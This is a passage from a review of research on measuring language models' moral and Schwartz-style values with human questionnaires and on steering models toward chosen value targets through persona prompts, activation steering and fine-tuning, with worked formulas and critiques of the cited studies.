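To express how close a model is to the Norwegians in one number, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

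d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ is the five human averages, and Σ is the table of how much people's scores vary and how they vary together. Plain squared distance, which earlier sections used for value targets, weights every gap equally. Mahalanobis distance gives a gap less weight if people often differ in that way and more if they rarely do.

With only two foundations the formula is short enough to do by hand. If z₁ and z₂ are the model's gaps in standard deviations and r is the correlation between the two foundations,

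d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Loyalty and authority correlate at .67 among the Norwegians. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both (26.2 on loyalty and 26.5 on authority) has d² = (1 − 1.34 + 1) / (1 − 0.449), or about 1.2. A model that is one standard deviation above average on loyalty but one below on authority (26.2 and 17.5) has d² = (1 + 1.34 + 1) / 0.551, or about 6.1. If the two foundations were unrelated, d² would be 2 for both models. The second model's d² is about five times as large because far fewer Norwegians combine high loyalty with low authority than score high on both.

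The average squared distance of people in a sample from their own centre is always about equal to the number of scores, so the Norwegian average is 5. Gemma 4, at 5.42, is about as far from the centre as an ordinary respondent. The program that gives every digit the same probability is at about 3.8, calculated from the study's published averages and correlations, so random answers are closer to the Norwegian centre than Gemma 4's. This is a good reason to have an attention check, and also a reason not to interpret a small distance as moral similarity.

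Andersen and Dichas then reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement and 6 the weakest, and converted the answers back. A person who reads the labels would give essentially the same answers. Gemma 4's squared distance fell from 5.42 to 2.80, and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check fell from 99% to 30%, apparently because its answers depended more on the position of the digit than on the label beside it.

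The researchers couldn't tell which order gave more accurate scores, so they averaged the two sets of scores for the two models that passed in both orders. This is a sensible compromise, but it cancels the bias only if the bias is equally strong in both directions.

### What a persona did, and what a vector did

Next, they put a persona prompt before each item. The one they relied on describes an adult Norwegian, probably a little better educated than average, who grew up in a Nordic welfare society and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. It doesn't mention any of the foundations or include scores.

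| Model | d² before | d² with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B (normal scale order only) | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |

These are large shifts for a few sentences of Norwegian, but reversing the answer scale alone had cut Gemma 4's distance by 48%, more than the persona did. The word "moderate" may also explain much of the change. Gemma 4 differed from the Norwegians most obviously in its near-maximum care and fairness scores, and any instruction to be moderate would pull those down. A persona describing a moderate person from another country would test whether the model drew on anything specifically Norwegian, but none of the study's five personas does this. There was also no second Norwegian sample, so the persona was checked against the same people it was written to resemble.

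Personas can also move a model in a chosen direction. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona for the individualizing foundations and another for the binding ones, then added up how much higher each cluster's average score was under its own persona than under the other persona. The largest possible total is 60 points. Gemma 4 reached 32.6 and the two Qwen3 models 20 to 22, while NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed below 2. If no instruction can move a model's questionnaire score, the model is probably not responding to the content of the items.

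The other intervention was a simple form of activation steering. The researchers ran each model on a sentence about never failing one's family, group and country, and on another about betraying them without hesitation. They subtracted the model's average internal state at one layer for the second sentence from that for the first, then added five times the difference at that layer while the model answered the questionnaire. In Gemma 4, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, less than authority (8.4) or purity (5.9), while care and fairness each fell by nearly 8. This flattened the profile, leaving all five scores between 26.9 and 30.6. In the two Qwen3 models, the five scores ended up within 0.13 points of one another.

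Pushing Gemma 4 the other way, toward betrayal, should have lowered its loyalty score but raised it by 1.0. The model's distance was then 1.87, the smallest in the series, even though all five of its scores were 2.7 to 6.3 points above the Norwegian averages. The formula counts this as a minor difference because people who score high on one foundation tend to score high on the others.

The researchers used one pair of sentences and one layer, and chose the steering strength by testing NorMistral-7B, which had failed the attention check. So the result is weak evidence about activation steering in general, but it shows why a single distance can't replace looking at all five scores.

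### Whether there is a trait to measure

Each item in the Norwegian study was a separate conversation, so the study can't show whether a model's answers correlate as people's do, with loyalty rising alongside authority. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested this for personality. They collected 401 sets of answers to two questionnaires from each of three OpenAI models and compared them with answers from 365 British adults. One questionnaire measures six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other has 42 items measuring dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

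GPT-3.5 Turbo had higher average scores than the humans on sadistic cruelty and on rage at being denied something one feels entitled to. But these averages are misleading on their own. Among the humans, people who scored higher on honesty and humility tended to score lower on the dark traits, with correlations from −.33 to −.57. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, all four correlations were about +.41. Its more sadistic sets of answers also tended to be more humble, so the scores don't describe a coherent character.

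Factor analysis gave equally odd results for the GPT models. The people's answers fitted the expected six traits only moderately, with a CFI of .75, but in an exploratory analysis, which doesn't specify the factors in advance, most items grouped with others from the same trait. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and the analysis of GPT-4's answers never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items all 401 times, so those items could not be correlated with others. In the exploratory analysis of the GPT answers, the strongest pattern was the direction of the wording, as the first factor consisted almost entirely of items worded against their trait, such as being disorganised at work for conscientiousness.

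Peereboom and colleagues conclude that questionnaires for humans don't validly measure the same traits in these models, and that the models may not have those traits at all. The first conclusion is well supported for these questionnaires and models. The second is harder to establish because, as they note, the 401 sets of answers from one model may be more like one person filling in the form 401 times, with only small random variation, and factor analysis can't find a trait that doesn't vary. They reply that the correlations should still have gone in the usual direction. It's hard to see why, since there's no reason to expect random variation in one person's answers to follow the differences between people.

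For a value target, a score needs to carry over to other situations, but it may not matter whether the model has the trait in the human sense. If a model scores 30 on loyalty and gives the same advice about family quarrels as a model that scores 15, the score describes only how the model answers questionnaires. Andersen and Dichas count Qwen3-8B as an example of the phantom problem. With the reversed scale, the model's probability of passing the attention check was 30% on its own and 98% when the prompt told it to be a Norwegian who answers attentively. The profile it produced with that prompt reflects the role at least as much as the model.

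### Judging scenes

A questionnaire that asks respondents to describe themselves is an awkward fit for a chatbot, which has no country to defend and no elders to respect. Vignettes avoid this problem by asking for a judgement about somebody else. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave all 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from six companies and had each model rate how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 to 4. In one vignette, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness). In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample from a 2015 study.

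The models ranked the scenes roughly as the Americans did. On average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. This resembles the difference between American liberals and conservatives, but Kirgis suggests another possible cause. Companies train their models to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty, as it does for the employee in the example, who is telling the truth about his company. If that is the reason, a low loyalty score partly reflects a concern for honesty, which has no scale of its own.

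Kirgis found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models lie further from the human baseline, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other results. Kirgis reduced the ratings to two dimensions, which can distort distances, and read the trend off the resulting plot without reporting a distance for each model. The study used only one human sample. It also can't show whether the shift comes from size, the training text or the later training in which companies teach a model how to behave.

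Kirgis also checked which foundations correlate across models. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, care correlated with authority and purity but not with fairness. Kirgis takes the results as some support for using the theory on language models. But the 21 models came from only six companies, and models from the same company are not independent respondents because they share data and training methods.

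One problem with scenes is that the answer can depend on what came before. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, had GPT-4o write 3,302 dilemmas that get worse over five steps. In the paper's opening example, you find a wallet when you badly need money, then a stranger who doesn't seem to know the wallet claims it, and then the stranger pulls out a knife. At each step, nine models chose between two actions that stood for different values, with their earlier choices in view.

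Wu and colleagues scored each value from −0.5 (the model never chooses it) to +0.5 (the model always does). Care was the steadiest, between +0.13 and +0.24 for every model at every step. Fairness rose from +0.03 to +0.18 in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while purity fell from +0.02 to −0.08 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. So a purity score measured on single scenes might have the wrong sign for a long conversation with rising stakes.

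The other problem is deciding which value an action expresses. Wu and colleagues had three language models label the actions by majority vote, and people decided only when all three models disagreed. The models' counts were fairly close for care but differed more for some other values. For example, one model labeled 5,402 actions as conformity and another labeled 3,679.

### Who decided what the survey items mean

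Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, faced the same decision on a much larger scale. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family, and turned the answers of 106 models and about 95,000 people into scores on the ten Schwartz values. Each model answered every question under 625 described situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and rank.

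Five language models assigned each question to Schwartz values by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues cite a question about how important friends are in your life as an example of high confidence, because all five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for the welfare of people close to you, seems a much better match. Under the models' mapping, someone who says friends are very important gets the maximum score for both stimulation (wanting excitement) and conformity (restraint), which belong to opposing groups on the circle.

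Agreement between five models is weak evidence that a label is right, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. At least four of the five were also among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The mapping also produces an odd result for humans. Power ranks second of the ten values in the global human average, but it usually ranks at or near the bottom in surveys that use Schwartz's own questionnaires.

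People and models went through the same mapping, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the names of the values. The models formed a tight cluster outside the range of human answers. The average distance from the global human mean was 0.98 for the closed models in the main comparison and 0.75 for the open ones, compared with 0.53 for people. The paper describes many of the models as "high in stimulation", which relies too much on the value names.

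This study also complicates Kirgis's finding about size. Among OpenAI's models, the full versions were closer to people than the mini versions: 0.95 for GPT-4o against 1.14 for GPT-4o mini, and 1.03 for GPT-4.1 against 1.07 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5, at 0.97, was closer than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest at 1.51, while Claude Opus 4.6 was near the human figure at 0.61. Whether larger models are further from people seems to depend on the questions and which people they are compared with.

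Zhang and colleagues also compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. On average, reasoning raised hedonism scores by 0.056 and achievement scores by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. These shifts are small, but reading the probability of the first digit misses them, and many current models reason before they answer.

### Scoring what a model writes

Chatbots mostly give users paragraphs and very few ratings. Scoring those paragraphs measures what a value target is supposed to govern, but a person or program has to recognise the values in the prose. The evaluator for Value FULCRA did this with three labels for each value and was least accurate on the values that mattered most in its own examples.

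A finer list of values makes the task harder. The 19-value detectors in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* used 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and the best combination reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.332, where 1 is perfect. If missed cases and false detections were equally common, the detectors would find about a third of the real cases, and about two thirds of their detections would be false. Rare values and neighbours on the circle, such as benevolence and universalism, are especially hard.

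Much of the improvement came from adjusting the cut-off for reporting a value. A detector calculates a probability for each value and usually reports those above 50%, so it misses rare values, whose probabilities seldom get that high. Adjusting the cut-off raised a plain detector's score from 0.282 to 0.315, while extra information such as the topic of the text and dictionaries of moral words made no reliable difference. A company that scored its chatbot with the default cut-off would conclude that the chatbot hardly ever expresses humility or hedonism, partly because the cut-off misses those values.

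Detectors of this kind detect only whether a value is present, but a target also includes its strength. The simplest way to measure strength is to ask a language model to rate a text from −10 to +10. Models often disagree even about the sign of such ratings, and disagree less when they rank texts, as noted in the opening section. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on other measures.

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
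|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking is steadier than rating because it doesn't depend on how generous a judge is. Suppose one model rates three texts +7, +2 and −1 on security, and a stricter model rates them +3, −2 and −5. The models differ by four points on every text and disagree about the sign of the middle one, but they put the texts in the same order. Japanese respondents probably rated questionnaire items in a similarly strict way, and ranking removes the effect of that strictness without anyone having to estimate it.

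To turn an order back into a strength, Kim and colleagues built a set of reference texts, or anchors, for each value. Language models compared 10,000 texts per value, mostly in pairs, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to find the strengths that best explained the results. In this model, a text with strength a beats a text with strength b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so equal strengths give 50% and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The researchers then rescaled the strengths to run from −10 to +10.

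A judge model ranks each new chatbot answer alongside five anchors spread across the scale. After three rounds with different anchors, the answer gets the strength that makes those rankings most likely. In the simplest case, an answer ranked above an anchor of strength 0 and below one of strength 2 gets a strength of 1.

In a study with 25 evaluators, the reference set's scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four single models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people compared two texts, they ranked them in the same order as the reference set 85.3% of the time.

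The method takes more computation, since every score requires several calls to a judge model. It also can't correct a judge that misinterprets the value, because the judge can produce a wrong ranking as consistently as a right one. Kim and colleagues built the scale for each value separately, so a +5 on hedonism and a +5 on security are not the same strength. Squared distance from a target still adds up the gaps on all the values as if the scales were the same. The zero point is also uncertain, because a ranking shows that one text supports security more than another, but not where support ends and opposition begins. A developer who sets a value to 0 because the chatbot should stay neutral depends on that boundary.

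## Steering a model toward a chosen point

Developers have three main ways to move a chatbot toward a value target. The simplest is a persona prompt, such as "You are a person who strongly values tradition." It changes only the text the model reads, so anyone who can edit the prompt can change the target. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal state while it runs, and developers can adjust the target by changing a multiplier on that direction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Adjusting the target then takes another round of training or a separate copy of the model for each target.

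### Persona prompts with a strength

Kim and colleagues tested persona prompts on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond differently. The personas covered 32 values: 12 from Schwartz, six moral foundations (liberty is the sixth), seven moral duties such as gratitude, and seven groups of human rights. Each persona strongly rejected (−2), slightly rejected (−1), slightly valued (+1) or strongly valued (+2) one of these values. The models answered 500 questions with and without the personas, and the researchers used their ranking method to score the answers from −10 to +10.

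Kim and colleagues published all ten models' answers to a question about whether to make a large donation to charity or buy a luxury you have been saving for. The models were asked to answer as a persona who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. Seven chose the luxury, Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the role, and Microsoft's Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Qwen3 chose to donate, reasoning that a donation would go against the interests of the people close to the persona.

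Qwen3's answer is compatible with the persona, even though it sounds perverse. A charity mostly helps strangers, which is universalism rather than benevolence. The seven models that kept the luxury treated a request for low benevolence as a request for selfishness in general.

Across all questions, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely moved, especially when the persona rejected benevolence or universalism. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, Mistral 3.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss moved clearly upward and moderately downward. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. The reasons Phi-4 and Claude barely moved seem to differ. Claude often refused to answer as someone who rejects those two values, while Phi-4 rarely refused and gave balanced answers instead. When a model refuses, the user can at least see that the target had no effect.

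Models' resistance to negative personas is partly welcome, since few people need a hostile chatbot. But some reasonable targets are negative. An artist might want a model that scores low on conformity, for example, but conformity scores hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism scores rose when the persona valued hedonism but hardly fell when the persona rejected it. Security scores mostly fell, because they were already so high that they had little room to rise.

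The trouble with conformity may come partly from how the prompt describes it. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced a value with its parts. Personas who rejected conformity still gave answers averaging +4.7, clearly in favour of it. When they instead rejected its two parts (following rules and avoiding upsetting others), the average was −1.7. For benevolence, the averages were similar, at −3.3 for the value itself and −3.7 for caring and dependability.

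Users rarely describe themselves in value scores, so Kim and colleagues also tried a prompt with three statements that the user had supposedly written or agreed with. The models had to infer the value and its strength. They ranked in the same order as before, but the largest shifts were smaller. When the statements were nasty, Claude replied that it couldn't judge anyone's character from a few isolated remarks, which is sensible but doesn't count as steering.

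### Several values at once

A realistic target specifies several values at once. When Kim and colleagues steered on two similar values, the effects roughly added up, and a target of (2, 1) produced noticeably different answers from a target of (1, 2). Opposed values instead traded off against each other. When a persona strongly rejected both conformity and hedonism, the answers often scored much lower on one but barely changed or even rose slightly on the other. Schwartz's theory predicts something similar in people, who should find it hard to put two opposed values at the bottom of their priorities.

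The researchers then gave the models five values at once, with target strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in varying order. The value at +2 largely determined the answers. Values with negative targets usually moved toward neutral without becoming negative. With universalism at +2, benevolence came out near neutral despite its target of −2, and conformity could fall despite a target of +1.

So a target with five entries worked more like one main value with small adjustments. Two users who put universalism first but disagree about everything else would get similar answers, even if the developer had recorded their differences correctly.

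The effect of a persona prompt also fades over a long conversation. In the first turn of a 100-turn conversation, Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 a persona that either valued or rejected benevolence, and they never repeated it. The models' answers drifted back toward neutral, slightly faster when the persona rejected benevolence. To counter this, a developer can repeat the instruction or use a method that acts on every answer.

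### Finding a direction and adding it

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied activation steering to 14 open models, which were the base and chatbot versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The base versions only predict text, while the chatbot versions have had further training.

GPT-5 mini first wrote new scenes in the style of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and experts checked them. Each of the five foundations ended up with more than 200 scenes. Another 216 scenes showed breaches of social convention, which are odd or rude but not immoral. Thirty-nine participants rated the original and generated moral scenes about equally wrong, at 3.45 and 3.31 out of 5.

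The researchers ran each model on every scene and recorded its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, at the last word. To get a direction for care, they averaged the states for the care scenes, subtracted the average for the convention scenes, and rescaled the difference to length 1. They did this separately at each layer, one of the successive steps in which the model processes text. While the model answered a question, they added a multiple of the direction to its state at one layer:

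new state = old state + α × direction

Suppose each list has two numbers, and the care scenes average (5, 2) while the convention scenes average (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's state on some question is (1, 0) and α is 2, the new state is (2.2, 1.6). A negative α pushes the model away from care.

Some models have much larger internal states than others, so the same α can push one model much harder than another. Yu and colleagues therefore expressed each push as a share of the state's typical length at that layer, which they estimated from 10,000 web pages. They tried seven pushes from −20% to +20%.

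After each push the model answered MFQ-2, and the researchers averaged the possible answer digits, weighting each by its probability, as in the Norwegian study. They combined equality and proportionality into one fairness score. A model passed on a foundation if its score there rose in a nearly straight line as the push got stronger. Of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 passed, all except care and authority in the chatbot version of Qwen3.

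This result is good but easy to overrate. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest acceptable line, so 68 of 70 means a suitable layer almost always exists. They measured the slope on the same questionnaire they used to choose the layer, which tends to make slopes look steeper than they would on new questions.

A linear effect can also be very small. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope is 0.41 in the base version and 1.42 in the chatbot version, so the maximum push of 20% raises scores by 0.08 and 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. For Mistral 7B, the slopes are 0.13 and 2.62, and the same push raises scores by 0.03 and 0.52 points. A rise of 0.28 is the size of the raw loyalty gap between the French and Swiss samples.

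Training a base model into a chatbot made Llama and Mistral easier to steer but cut the slopes of the Qwen models to between a quarter and a half of their base-model values. Steering also moved some foundations more than others. In the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B, the same push moved care about three times as much as loyalty and nearly six times as much as authority.

Yu and colleagues also tried finer-grained steering on four of the models, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the internal state down into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For example, one feature near Llama's care direction responds to graphic descriptions of suffering. Adding the ten features closest to a foundation's direction moved the questionnaire score more than adding the direction itself in 17 of 20 comparisons.

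### Shared structure or missing control

Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering carries over to other questionnaires. They built a new direction that runs from authority to care, pushed the models along it, and gave them Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire and a question about political views. Psychologists would expect a push toward care to raise benevolence and universalism, lower tradition and conformity, and make the answers more liberal.

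The four Schwartz values moved in the expected direction in 43 of 56 cases, or 77%. The paper reports 76% of 84 cases, but that count includes two broader groups that partly repeat the same values. Some of the slopes were very small, and in the base version of Mistral every value moved in the wrong direction.

Yu and colleagues write in their main text that steering shifted political ideology as the theory predicts, but only four of the 14 models became more liberal, while four didn't move and six became more conservative. They attribute this to the noise of a single question and to chatbot training that discourages models from placing themselves politically. The training may explain the four that didn't move, which were all chatbots. It doesn't explain the six that became more conservative, because four of them were base models without that training.

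One reading of the Schwartz result is that the models learned from human text that care goes with benevolence, and authority with tradition. If so, the direction captures a concern that shows up across questionnaires, and the effect of steering doesn't come only from the wording of MFQ-2.

It could also mean that the developer can't change one value without changing others. Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to be more caring but no less respectful of religious custom. Steering that raises care but lowers tradition would not meet that request, even if it closely matches the psychology of the average person.

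Both readings are probably right, since a model that has learned how values go together will tend to move them together. To find out how much control remains, researchers would have to steer on each foundation in turn and measure all five each time. Yu and colleagues report only the change in the steered foundation's own score, so a push toward loyalty that raised all five foundations equally would still count as a success.

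Steering a model toward loyalty or authority may also move it toward the other. Yu and colleagues ran Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation through 14 models and measured the distance between the groups in standard deviations. Loyalty and authority were between 0.06 and 0.27 apart in all 14. By comparison, purity and authority were 0.82 apart in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the Norwegian study, a push toward loyalty raised authority more than it raised loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, so unintended changes may not follow the familiar split into individualizing and binding foundations.

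### From questionnaire answers to prose

Kim and colleagues were more pessimistic about activation steering. They tested it on one model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, and scored the prose it wrote. Control was limited even when they took the largest effect over a wide range of steering strengths. A small trained network that fed values into the model without a written prompt did no better.

Scoring may be one reason for the gap between the two studies. Suppose a model gives a questionnaire item a 3 with 90% probability and a 4 with 10%, for an average of 3.10. If steering raises the probability of a 4 to 38%, the average becomes 3.38, the same 0.28-point rise as in Llama. Yet the model's most likely answer is still 3, so a user would probably notice no change. Yu and colleagues changed the state only at the last position before the digit, and their models didn't write any prose.

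The studies may also disagree less than they seem to. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range from 1 to 5. The same share of Kim and colleagues' range from −10 to +10 would be 1.4 points, which might well count as limited control. Kim and colleagues also tested only a Qwen model, and Yu and colleagues found Qwen chatbots hard to steer. Scoring both questionnaire answers and prose from the same steered model would show how much the scoring method matters, but neither study did this.

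Other researchers have changed models' prose with stronger steering. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a method called ConVA. They suspected that steering directions pick up topics along with values. When they asked GPT-4o for texts for and against security, words like "online", "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the texts in favour, so a direction built from these texts would partly represent computers and money. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each text in favour as one against, keeping the scene and sentence structure. Before this change, the two sides shared three of their 25 most frequent words. Afterwards, they shared 17.

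From these pairs the researchers trained a simple classifier for each of the ten Schwartz values. It computes a score, w·e + b, from the internal state e and converts the score into a probability that the text expresses the value. The steering direction is w, rescaled to length 1. Instead of a fixed push, ConVA adds the smallest one that brings the probability up to a chosen threshold:

push = (s − w·e − b) / |w|

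Here s is the score at the threshold, which is about 2.2 for a threshold of 90%. If the current score is −1 (a probability of 27%) and w has length 0.5, the push is 3.2 / 0.5 = 6.4. If the current score is 3 (95%), the push is zero. ConVA repeats this at every word and in many layers, but leaves out the last five because steering there made the text less fluent. A separate program, which Jin and colleagues call a gate, turns steering off for questions unrelated to the value.

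ConVA was tested on Llama 2 7B, a chatbot from 2023, with 100 questions per value, each asking it to choose between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. Three people judged that the model put the value first in 79% to 87% of its answers with ConVA, 47% to 52% with ordinary activation steering, and 30% to 43% with a persona prompt.

So activation steering can change prose, at least when it acts on every word and many layers. The persona prompts did much worse here than with most of Kim and colleagues' models, perhaps because Llama 2 is older and smaller. The test was also easier, because picking one of two actions is closer to answering a questionnaire than to writing an essay, and the judges said only whether the value came first. ConVA wasn't built to hit a particular strength, such as +1 rather than +2.

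ConVA also worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. That would help a company worried about manipulation. It would also prevent users from changing the values by asking, so it would matter more who sets the target.

Jin and colleagues steered one value at a time, and report that their early attempts to steer several at once went poorly. They also found that some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, have similar directions inside the model. Steering toward security would therefore tend to raise self-direction too.

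### Why values leak into one another

Spillover is the unintended change in a model's other values when a developer steers it on one. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron et al., 2026) works out how much spillover to expect and how to cancel it.

The cause is the angle between directions. The cosine of this angle is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the loyalty and authority directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. A step of length 1 along loyalty then also moves the model 0.7 along authority, just as someone who walks northeast also gets further north. A developer who asks for (1, 0), meaning more loyalty and the same authority, gets (1, 0.7). Doubling the push gives (2, 1.4), which also doubles the unwanted change in authority.

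To cancel the leak, the developer pushes further along loyalty and backward along authority. The right amounts are 1.96 and −1.37:

- along loyalty: 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1
- along authority: 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0

For any number of values, the correct multipliers are G⁻¹w, where w lists the requested changes and G is the matrix of cosines between the directions. The correction takes very little compute, but it can require a larger steering vector.

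| Request (loyalty, authority) | Change without correction | Corrected multipliers | Length of corrected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.7) | (1.96, −1.37) | 1.40 |
| (1, 1) | (1.7, 1.7) | (0.59, 0.59) | 1.08 |
| (1, −1) | (0.3, −0.3) | (3.33, −3.33) | 2.58 |

A request to raise or lower loyalty and authority together needs a smaller push than a request for high loyalty and low authority. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian study is also larger when high loyalty is combined with low authority. The squared length of the corrected push, wᵀG⁻¹w, has the same formula as that distance, but uses cosines between directions instead of correlations between people's scores.

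The correction is exact for the internal state at the steered layer. It doesn't guarantee the same result in the text, because the rest of the model still has to turn that state into words and a direction may represent its value poorly.

### Testing the correction on climate questions

Pan and colleagues took 1,255 climate questions from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites. A language model labelled them with 12 candidate values inspired by Schwartz and moral foundations theory. The researchers merged overlapping values and kept four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. These four captured 82.5% of the variation in the labels. The researchers calculated each value's direction as the average difference between the model's state under a persona prompt for that value and under a neutral prompt.

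The main test used Llama 3.2 3B, a small chatbot, and 200 of the questions. For each question and each value, the researchers generated a steered answer and an unsteered one. A judge model then picked the answer that put more emphasis on the steered value, and made a separate comparison for each of the other three values. If steering had no effect, the steered answer would win half the time. Pan and colleagues call the win rate on the steered value the target effect and the average win rate on the other values the spillover. The net effect is the target effect minus the spillover.

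| Steered value | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| Technology and economics | 53.0% | 39.6% | 13.4% |
| Social justice | 60.5% | 37.2% | 23.2% |
| Future generations | 48.8% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| Average, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Average, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, and the difference is statistically reliable, but most of the gain came from lower spillover. The target effect rose by only 1.6 points and is still modest. If steering made an obvious difference in some answers and none in the rest, a win rate of 56.8% would mean it made a difference in about 14% of them.

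Lower spillover is also not always better. A request of 0 means that a value should stay the same, which corresponds to a win rate of 50%. At 42.9%, the steered answers emphasized the other three values less than the unsteered answers did. This loss raises the net effect as if it were an improvement. In the row for future generations, steering slightly lowered the emphasis on the value it was meant to raise, yet the net effect is positive because the emphasis on the other values fell further.

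Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since an answer of limited length that devotes more words to justice has fewer left for costs. One example question was how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s. The uncorrected answer was purely technical even though it was steered toward social justice. The corrected answer kept the statistics and added the effect on low-income and minority residents.

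The correction helped in every comparison that Pan and colleagues report, but the gains varied. With the same kind of direction on Llama 3.1 8B, the net effect rose from 1.0% to 3.4% on 100 questions. The gain was 4.7 points on Qwen2.5 7B and 11.7 points on a separate set of medical ethics questions. With 8 or 10 climate values, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the chosen one, giving net effects of about −3.5%, while corrected steering gave positive net effects of 9.0% and 6.7%. This is encouraging for a Schwartz target, which has ten entries.

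All the main tests asked for one value at a time, so a high score doesn't show that a model can match a whole profile. The judge is another weak point, because a second judge model, GPT-4o, gave almost the same average results but agreed with the first only moderately on individual pairs of answers.

A plain instruction to emphasize the value had a net effect of 16.9%, slightly above the 14.0% for corrected activation steering, though the difference could be chance. Rewording the instruction changed its strength by a factor of two, which is a good argument for a method whose strength can be set numerically. Combining an instruction with corrected steering raised the net effect to 27.7%.

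### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers to a survey, which is much simpler than the usual approach of using many carefully chosen examples. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values, turned them into 16,000 questions that ask for a rating from 1 to 6, and recorded how each of three open models rated the statements. To make a model value security less, they trained it to rate every security statement 1 and keep its old ratings for the rest, to limit spillover to other values.

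Nie and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to write "1" next to statements about security also gives different advice. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security would side with the writer, and someone who doesn't would be more likely to side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with its main value and the verdicts to expect from people who care a lot about that value and people who don't. Two people checked the labels on 290 posts and found them mostly reasonable, rating the values 4.10 and the verdicts 4.38 out of 5 on average.

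The researchers measured how far the verdict probabilities shifted in the expected direction. If ten points of probability move from "not at fault" to "at fault" in the loan case, that counts as a gain of 20.

| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on survey ratings | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
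| Activation steering, better of two versions | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.18 |

For Llama, a gain of 10.58 corresponds to moving about five percentage points of probability from one verdict to the other. That is a small change for a single user, but training on bare numbers did change judgements of real conflicts. Fine-tuning beat the two alternatives in all three models, although ConVA's results suggest that a more elaborate form of activation steering might have done better.

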